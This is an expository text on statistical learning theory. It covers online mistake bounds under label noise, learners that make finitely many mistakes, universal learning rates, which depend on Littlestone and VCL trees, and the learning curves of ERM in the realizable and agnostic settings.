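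Random noise costs less than labels chosen by an adversary. Suppose a hypothesis in the class gives the true labels, and noise flips each label independently with probability at most γ < 1/2. The adversary still chooses the instances. Ben-David and colleagues count mistakes against the true labels, which the learner never sees, and prove that their expected number is at most

ln(N)/(1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))).

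With d = 10 and γ = 1/4, this bound is about 575 for 10,000 rounds and 918 for a million, although the noise may flip about 2,500 labels in the first case and 250,000 in the second. The bound grows like log T instead of √T, much as Massart noise allows faster learning from i.i.d. data. The logarithm is necessary for some classes, such as the class of functions that output 1 on exactly k instances of an infinite set. On this class, SOA makes at most k mistakes without noise, but with noise every learner makes at least on the order of k log T.

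### Finitely many mistakes without a fixed limit

The integer thresholds also have infinite Littlestone dimension, because the integers from 1 to 2ᵏ − 1 give a tree of depth k for every k. So no learner has a fixed limit on its mistakes that holds for every realizable sequence, but some learner makes only finitely many mistakes on each one.

The learner predicts 1 until it makes its first mistake, on some instance a with label 0. Only the a thresholds h₀, …, h_{a−1} then fit, and the halving algorithm makes at most log₂ a more mistakes on them. If a is a million, the total is at most 20. The adversary can make the total as large as it likes by choosing a large enough a, but that choice then caps the number of later mistakes. If the adversary never reveals a 0, the learner makes no mistakes.

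This learner has to be improper. If a learner always chose a threshold h_z before seeing the next instance, the adversary could present z + 1 with label 1 every time. The learner would be wrong in every round, although every prefix would be realizable. For example, placing the threshold at the largest instance with label 1 works well on i.i.d. data but fails in this way on the sequence (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1), ….

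The thresholds on [0, 1] differ from the integer thresholds because they have a single tree that goes on forever. For the integers, every tree becomes finite below the first branch labelled 0. Bousquet and colleagues proved that this is the decisive difference for every class:

- If the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, some learner makes only finitely many mistakes on every realizable sequence.
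- If it has an infinite Littlestone tree, an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make a mistake in every round.

The second part holds because the adversary can walk down the infinite tree, contradicting the learner at every step. For the first part, Bousquet and colleagues use an infinite game between a questioner and an answerer. In each round, the questioner names an instance and the answerer labels it. The answerer wins as soon as no hypothesis fits all the answers, and the questioner wins if the game never ends. A winning strategy for the questioner chooses each instance based on the answers so far, and ensures that some hypothesis always fits them. Such a strategy is equivalent to an infinite Littlestone tree.

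If there is no such infinite tree, the answerer has a winning strategy, by the theorem of Gale and Stewart mentioned earlier. If it had none, the questioner could name an instance in every round for which neither answer would give the answerer a winning strategy. The answerer would then never win, because a position it has already won counts as one where it has a winning strategy. The questioner would therefore win, which contradicts the assumption that there is no infinite tree.

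For each instance, the learner works out which label the answerer's winning strategy would give and predicts the opposite. A correct prediction leaves the imaginary game unchanged. After a wrong one, the true label is the answerer's label, so the learner adds the example to the game as a completed round. If the learner kept making mistakes forever, then after finitely many rounds no hypothesis would fit the examples in the game. But the adversary must keep every prefix realizable, so the learner can make only finitely many mistakes.

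Gale and Stewart's theorem proves only that a winning strategy exists. To describe one, Bousquet and colleagues extend the Littlestone dimension to *ordinals*, which continue the whole numbers with ω, ω + 1 and so on. The learner then predicts as SOA does, and each mistake lowers the ordinal. An ordinal cannot decrease forever, so the mistakes must stop. The integer thresholds have dimension ω, so the first instance on a path limits how much longer the path can be. If the instances include the negative integers and the thresholds can be anywhere among them, the dimension is ω + 1, and it can take two instances to set the limit. For example, if the instance 0 has label 1, infinitely many thresholds remain possible until some larger instance has label 0.

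The agnostic counterpart is regret that grows more slowly than T on every sequence, at a rate that may depend on the sequence. The same classes allow this. The learner again simulates experts, but with no fixed number of rounds it needs infinitely many, so they cannot all start with weight 1. The algorithm in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) gives the i-th expert an initial weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so the weights sum to 1. For integer thresholds, an adversary that knows T can still cause an expected regret of T/2 by choosing a random path down a tree of depth T, but it cannot sustain this along a single infinite sequence.

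The two settings can differ again if the learner must be a computer program. Kalociński and Steifer point out that a program for realizable sequences may run forever on any other sequence without breaking its guarantee, but the simulated experts have to run such a program on samples that no hypothesis fits. Kalociński and Steifer construct a class for which some program makes finitely many mistakes on every realizable sequence, but no program achieves regret that grows more slowly than T on every sequence. If a program can list all the hypotheses in the class, computable learners exist in both settings or in neither.

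## How fast does error fall when the distribution stays fixed?

Sample complexity, like regret against an adversary, is a worst-case measure. For each sample size, it is determined by the distribution that is hardest at that size. In practice, the data usually come from a single source while the sample grows. One then observes a *learning curve*, which is the learner's expected risk, or expected excess risk in the agnostic setting, as a function of n under a fixed distribution P.

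An example with two instances shows how much fixing the distribution matters. Suppose x is 2 with probability p and 1 otherwise, the label of 1 is always 1, and the label of 2 is always 0. A learner that predicts label 1 for both instances until it has seen a label 0 makes errors only if 2 is missing from the sample, so its expected risk is p(1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01, that is about 0.0037 after 100 examples and 0.0000004 after 1,000. The learning curve for any fixed p falls exponentially, but if p may change with n, the largest expected risk is about 0.37/n, reached at p = 1/(n + 1).

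### Uniform and universal rates

Let R(n) be a function that tends to zero, such as 1/n. In the realizable setting, a class is learnable at the *uniform* rate R if

there are a learner and constants C, c > 0 such that, for every P with L* = 0 and every n, E[er(ĥ)] ≤ C·R(cn).

It is learnable at the *universal* rate R if

there is a learner such that, for every P with L* = 0, there are constants C, c > 0 with E[er(ĥ)] ≤ C·R(cn) for every n.

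The only change is that the constants are now chosen after P, so they may depend on it. The learner still doesn't know P. In the agnostic versions, P can be any distribution and the excess risk replaces the risk. A universal rate is optimal if, in addition, for every learner there is some P under which its learning curve is above a constant multiple of R(cn) for infinitely many n.

For classes with finite VC dimension, the optimal uniform rates are 1/n in the realizable setting and 1/√n in the agnostic one. The universal rates depend on which of two kinds of infinite tree the class has. One is an infinite Littlestone tree, whose existence also determines whether an online learner can make only finitely many mistakes. The other is an infinite *VCL tree* (for Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone), which has one instance at the top node, two at each node on the second level, three at each node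 on the third, and so on. A node with k instances has 2ᵏ branches, one for each labelling of those instances, and for every finite path, some hypothesis in the class must give all the labels along it.

A path down a VCL tree therefore passes through larger and larger shattered sets. A class of VC dimension d has no VCL tree with more than d levels. The class of all rules on the integers has an infinite VCL tree, because it shatters every finite set.

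Bousquet and colleagues determined the optimal universal rates in the realizable setting, and Hanneke and Moran did so in the agnostic setting:

| Class | Realizable | Agnostic | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ | Thresholds on 1 to 10 |
| Infinite, no infinite Littlestone tree | e⁻ⁿ | e^(−o(n)) | Integer thresholds |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | o(1/√n) | Thresholds on [0, 1] |
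| Infinite VCL tree | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow | All rules on the integers |

The rate e^(−o(n)) is *near-exponential*, meaning that for any function ψ(n) that grows more slowly than n, such as n/log n, some learner achieves the rate e^(−ψ(n)), but no learner achieves e⁻ⁿ. The rate o(1/√n) means that, for a single learner and every P, the excess risk multiplied by √n tends to zero. No learner achieves a specific rate of this kind, such as n^(−0.51), for every P. "Arbitrarily slow" means that some learner eventually succeeds under every P, but no rate holds for all P. However slowly a function R(n) tends to zero, every learner has some P for which its learning curve is above R(n), up to constants, for infinitely many n.

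Two of the smallest classes are exceptions. A class with one hypothesis has zero excess risk from the start. If a class consists of a rule and its opposite, one realizable example shows which is right, but the agnostic rate is still e⁻ⁿ.

### The learning curve of the integer thresholds

Let every label be 1 and let x = k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, the earlier example of a distribution that is realizable but not strictly realizable. Consider the learner that outputs the smallest threshold that fits, which is the one at the largest instance seen. It errs on a new instance only if that instance is larger than all n earlier ones. Each of the n + 1 instances is equally likely to be the unique largest, so the expected risk is

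Pr[the largest of n + 1 instances is unique] / (n + 1).

For this distribution, the probability in the numerator is close to 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 when n is large. The expected risk is therefore about 0.72/n, or 0.0007 after 1,000 examples.

The improper learner that outputs the constant 1 until a 0 appears makes no errors at all here. After the first 0, it can output any threshold that fits. This gives an exponential curve under every realizable distribution. Suppose some integer a with label 0 has positive probability. Once the sample contains a and every smaller integer of positive probability, any threshold that fits has zero risk. There are at most a such integers. If the least likely of them has probability p, the expected risk is at most

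a(1 − p)ⁿ.

No deterministic proper learner can match this. For any such learner, we can build a distribution on integers a₁ < a₂ < …, where aₖ has probability 2⁻ᵏ and every label is 1. Only finitely many samples of size 2ᵏ use just the instances a₁, …, aₖ, so we can choose a_{k+1} to be larger than every threshold the learner outputs on them. When n = 2ᵏ, the sample uses only these instances with probability (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ⁿ, which is at least 1/4. The learner is then wrong on a_{k+1} and everything after it, which has total probability 2⁻ᵏ = 1/n. So its expected risk is at least 1/(4n) for infinitely many n.

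### Finite classes with noise

For a finite class, ERM achieves the rate e⁻ⁿ even in the agnostic setting. Let Δ be the smallest positive excess risk of any hypothesis in the class. (If there is none, every hypothesis is best and ERM cannot go wrong.)

1. If every empirical risk is within less than Δ/2 of the corresponding risk, every best hypothesis has a lower empirical risk than every other hypothesis, so ERM returns a best one.
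2. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, this condition fails with probability at most 2|H|e^(−nΔ²/2).
3. The excess risk is never more than 1, so

E[er(ĥ)] − L* ≤ 2|H|e^(−nΔ²/2).

The constant in the exponent depends on P through Δ. Suppose H contains only the constant functions 0 and 1, and the label is 1 with probability 0.505, so that Δ = 0.01. The bound is then 4e^(−n/20,000), which stays above 1 until n is about 27,700. In the realizable setting, with the same |H| and Δ, the corresponding bound |H|(1 − Δ)ⁿ drops below 1 after 69 examples. The exponent scales with Δ² in the agnostic setting and roughly with Δ in the realizable one, which parallels the familiar difference between 1/ε² and 1/ε in sample size.

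No rate faster than exponential is possible. Hanneke and Moran show this with a single instance whose label is 1 with probability either 1/3 or 2/3. If the two cases are equally likely, every learner mistakes one for the other with probability greater than e⁻ⁿ once n is at least 5, and the mistake results in an excess risk of 1/3.

### Why noise costs infinite classes the exact exponential rate

An *infinite eluder sequence* is a sequence of examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … such that, for every i, some hypothesis in the class fits the first i − 1 examples but mislabels the i-th. For integer thresholds, (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1), … is an infinite eluder sequence because the threshold at i − 1 fits the first i − 1 examples but mislabels the i-th.

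Every infinite class has such a sequence. To construct one, pick an instance on which the hypotheses disagree, give it a label that infinitely many of them share, keep only those hypotheses, and repeat. A finite class has none, because each i needs a different hypothesis.

Hanneke and Moran use the eluder sequence to show that a learner cannot have an exponential curve under every noisy distribution. For integer thresholds, let x = k with probability 2⁻ᵏ in each of these distributions:

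- Under P₀, every label is 1 with probability 1 − β, where 0 < β < 1/2. The best prediction is always 1.
- Under Pᵢ, the labels below i are as in P₀, but every label from i onwards is 0.

Any learner that succeeds under Pᵢ must, for large n, usually predict 0 on the instance i. Now suppose the data come from P₀. With high probability, at most 4n·2⁻ⁱ examples have x ≥ i. Each of them has label 0 with probability β, so they all do with probability at least β^(4n·2⁻ⁱ). The sample then looks like one from Pᵢ, and the learner usually predicts 0 on i, which costs (1 − 2β)·2⁻ⁱ. For large enough n, the excess risk under P₀ is therefore at least

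(1/2)·(1 − 2β)·2⁻ⁱ·β^(4n·2⁻ⁱ).

With β = 1/4 and i = 10, this falls like e^(−0.0054n), and with i = 20 like e^(−0.0000053n). Since i can be arbitrarily large, no constant c > 0 makes e^(−cn) an upper bound. The same proof works for any infinite class, with its eluder sequence in place of the all-1 sequence. The proof uses only Massart noise, so bounding the label probabilities away from 1/2 does not restore the exact exponential rate.

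Without noise, a sample from P₀ can look like one from Pᵢ only if it contains no instance from i onwards. Such samples are rare under both distributions, so the learner can safely predict 1 when it receives one of them. With noise, the misleading samples are typical of Pᵢ, so the learner has to treat them as if they came from Pᵢ.

### What an infinite Littlestone tree costs

For thresholds on [0, 1], no default prediction works as the constant 1 does for integer thresholds. Bousquet and colleagues choose a path down an infinite Littlestone tree by tossing a fair coin at every node, and give the k-th instance on the path probability 2⁻ᵏ. A sample of n examples usually reaches a depth of about log₂ n. Deeper instances have total probability of order 1/n, and the learner can only guess their labels. The expected risk is therefore at least 1/(32n) for infinitely many n.

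In the agnostic setting, Hanneke and Moran also add noise to the labels on the path. Let φ(n) be any rate for which √n·φ(n) tends to zero. They give the k-th instance probability pₖ and choose a sample size nₖ at which to defeat the learner. The label of this instance agrees with the path with probability

1/2 + φ(nₖ)/(2pₖ),

so predicting it wrongly costs φ(nₖ). To detect such a small bias, a learner needs on the order of pₖ²/φ(nₖ)² copies of the instance, but the sample contains only about nₖpₖ. The learner fails if nₖφ(nₖ)² is well below pₖ, and this holds once nₖ is large enough. The remaining instances on the path must be so unlikely that the sample rarely contains one, because a deeper instance would reveal which branch the path took. The resulting excess risk is at least φ(nₖ)/30 for infinitely many k.

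A learner can do better than 1/√n under a fixed distribution P because the hypotheses it must compare disagree less as n grows. Comparing two hypotheses that disagree on a fraction r of instances involves a random error of order √(r/n). In the worst case r stays large as n grows, but under a fixed P a class with finite VC dimension is totally bounded, so hypotheses with nearly the best risk must get close to rules that attain it. Hanneke and Xu (2025) use this in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* to show that each hypothesis ERM might return lies within a shrinking distance of one with much smaller excess risk. The relevant r therefore tends to zero, and √(r/n) falls faster than 1/√n. How quickly r shrinks depends on P, so the rate has no more specific form.

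### How the agnostic learners work

The realizable learner of Bousquet and colleagues builds on the online learner that makes finitely many mistakes. Under a realizable distribution, the online learner eventually reaches zero risk, but the time of its last mistake is random and may have a very long tail. The full learner therefore splits half of the sample into batches of size b, runs the online learner on each batch, and takes a majority vote. If b is large enough for most batches to succeed, the vote fails only with exponentially small probability. The required b is unknown, so the full learner chooses the smallest b for which fewer than a quarter of the batch rules make an error on the other half of the sample.

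With noisy labels, the batches may not be realizable, and even the best rule errs on held-out data. Hanneke and Moran handle this by dividing the sample into three parts:

1. On the first part, the learner replaces the labels of each batch with all 2ᵇ possible labellings and runs the online learner on each version. This is the relabelling idea of Hopkins and colleagues. One version has the labels that a best rule would give.
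2. On the second part, it picks the rule with the fewest errors for each batch. It then chooses the smallest b for which at least 90% of these rules are not clearly worse than any rule from a larger batch size, and takes their majority vote.
3. On the third part, it compares the vote with a *Bayes-consistent* learner trained on the first part, one whose risk tends to the Bayes risk under every distribution. It outputs the vote unless the vote does clearly worse.

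The fallback in step 3 covers distributions that are not Bayes-realizable, where a Bayes-consistent learner eventually has negative excess risk. On Bayes-realizable distributions, the vote succeeds because any two rules that attain the Bayes risk agree wherever the two labels are not equally likely, so if most of the voters attain the Bayes risk, their majority vote does too.

The comparisons also show why the rate is near-exponential. For a comparison to be right with probability about 1 − e^(−ψ(n)), the learner has to ignore differences smaller than about √(ψ(n)/n). If ψ(n) were a fixed multiple of n, this tolerance would never shrink, and the learner might never distinguish a best rule from a slightly worse one.

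If the class has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, the online learner only has to choose, for any k instances, one labelling that it predicts will never occur. If that labelling occurs in the data, the learner revises its choices and may increase k. On a realizable sequence, the revisions eventually stop. The surviving choices define a partial concept class, whose hypotheses are defined on finite sets and never contain a forbidden labelling. This class has VC dimension less than k, so in the realizable setting the one-inclusion graph gives an expected risk of order k/n.

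For noisy data, Hanneke and Moran again try every relabelling of a batch and combine the resulting partial classes into one, whose VC dimension is of order b. Since ordinary ERM fails on partial classes, they use *transductive* ERM, which lists every labelling that the partial class can give to the training instances and the new instance x together, picks the one with the fewest errors on the first half of the training labels, and predicts its label for x. For Bayes-realizable distributions, this method achieves the rate o(1/√n). The proof cannot use total boundedness, so they treat the sample as the beginning of an infinite sequence and compare the labellings available at different lengths.

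### The learning curves of ERM

ERM is often much slower than the best learner. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, found its possible rates in the realizable setting, and their 2025 paper did the same for the agnostic one. Both papers assume that ERM breaks ties in the worst way. The table compares ERM with the optimal learner on six classes:

| Class | Best, realizable | ERM, realizable | Best, agnostic | ERM, agnostic |
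|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on 1 to 10 | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ |
| Integer thresholds | e⁻ⁿ | 1/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(1/√n) |
| Rules that output 1 on exactly one integer | e⁻ⁿ | log(n)/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(1/√n) |
| Thresholds on [0, 1] | 1/n | 1/n | o(1/√n) | o(1/√n) |
| Halfspaces in the plane | 1/n | log(n)/n | o(1/√n) | o(1/√n) |
| All rules on the integers | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

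In the agnostic setting, ERM's rate depends only on whether the class is finite and whether its VC dimension is finite. The rate is e⁻ⁿ for finite classes, o(1/√n) for infinite classes with finite VC dimension, and at best arbitrarily slow for classes with infinite VC dimension. In the realizable setting, infinite classes with finite VC dimension fall into two groups with different rates.

The logarithm comes from the coupon collector problem, as it did for proper learners in the worst case. For the single-integer rules, suppose every label is 0 and N integers share a total probability q equally. ERM's risk can be q/N until the sample contains all N integers, which takes about (N ln N)/q examples. When the sample size n is just below that number, q/N is about ln(N)/n. A single distribution with infinitely many such groups of integers, each much larger than the last, has the same effect at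 infinitely many sample sizes.

Hanneke and Xu call the general form of this structure an infinite *star-eluder sequence*. A *star set* is a set of instances with a central labelling, where for each instance some hypothesis disagrees with that labelling on that instance alone. A star-eluder sequence is made of successively larger star sets, all centred on the same rule, and each must be a star set for the hypotheses that fit all the earlier examples. Arbitrarily large star sets do not form such a sequence if their centres keep changing. They slow ERM's uniform rate to log(n)/n, but its universal rate can still be 1/n.

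The rate also depends on the target. ERM can be slower than exponential on realizable data only if the target labels every point of some infinite eluder sequence. For integer thresholds, only the constant 1 does this, because a single 0 leaves finitely many consistent thresholds. The constant 1 is not itself a threshold, so ERM learns exponentially fast under every strictly realizable distribution. The 1/n rate occurs only under distributions whose best-in-class risk is zero but is not attained by any threshold.

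### Fast learning with infinite VC dimension

Suppose the positive integers are divided into consecutive blocks of 1, 2, 3, … integers, and the class contains every rule that outputs 1 on some subset of a single block and 0 everywhere else. This class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite and no fixed number of examples is enough for all realizable distributions. Its optimal universal rates are still e⁻ⁿ and e^(−o(n)), the same as for integer thresholds. It has no infinite Littlestone tree, because the first label 1 on a path identifies the block and leaves finitely many hypotheses.

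In the realizable setting, a learner can output 1 on the integers it has seen with label 1 and 0 on all others. It errs only on unseen integers with label 1, which all lie in one block. If that block has k integers and p is the smallest positive probability among them, the expected risk after n examples is at most k(1 − p)ⁿ.

ERM can be arbitrarily slow on this class. Suppose every label is 0 and each integer in a block of k has probability q/k. ERM may return the rule that outputs 1 on every unseen integer in the block. This rule has risk above q/2 as long as the sample contains fewer than half of the block's integers. With q fixed, we can make this last for as many examples as we like by increasing k.

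Hanneke and Moran give a more natural example, the rules on pairs of positive integers that never switch from 1 to 0 when either number increases. This class also has infinite VC dimension and no infinite Littlestone tree. Conversely, finite VC dimension does not guarantee a fast curve. Bousquet and colleagues cite a 1998 result of Antos and Lugosi that, for every d, there is a class of VC dimension d for which every learner has a fixed realizable distribution that keeps its expected risk at or above nearly d/(2n) for infinitely many sample sizes n. For those classes, fixing the distribution improves the rate by at most a constant factor.

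### The missing constants

A universal rate does not tell anyone how many examples to collect. Take the block of one million integers in the class above, draw x uniformly from it, and fix each label by a fair coin toss. A learner can only guess the labels it has not seen, so its expected risk, averaged over the tosses, is at least

(1/2)·(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

This curve is exponential, but it is still at 0.45 after 100,000 examples and does not fall below 0.01 until about 3.9 million. A larger block would delay the fall further, and no single set of constants works for every block.

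The constant in front of ERM's rate can be made independent of P in some cases. Hanneke and Xu's 2024 paper determines such constants for the realizable setting, using dimensions based on star-eluder sequences and their counterparts for shattered sets. But the bounds hold only once n exceeds a threshold that still depends on P. By contrast, a sample-complexity bound such as (d + log(1/δ))/ε, with its constant filled in, can be evaluated before any data arrive.
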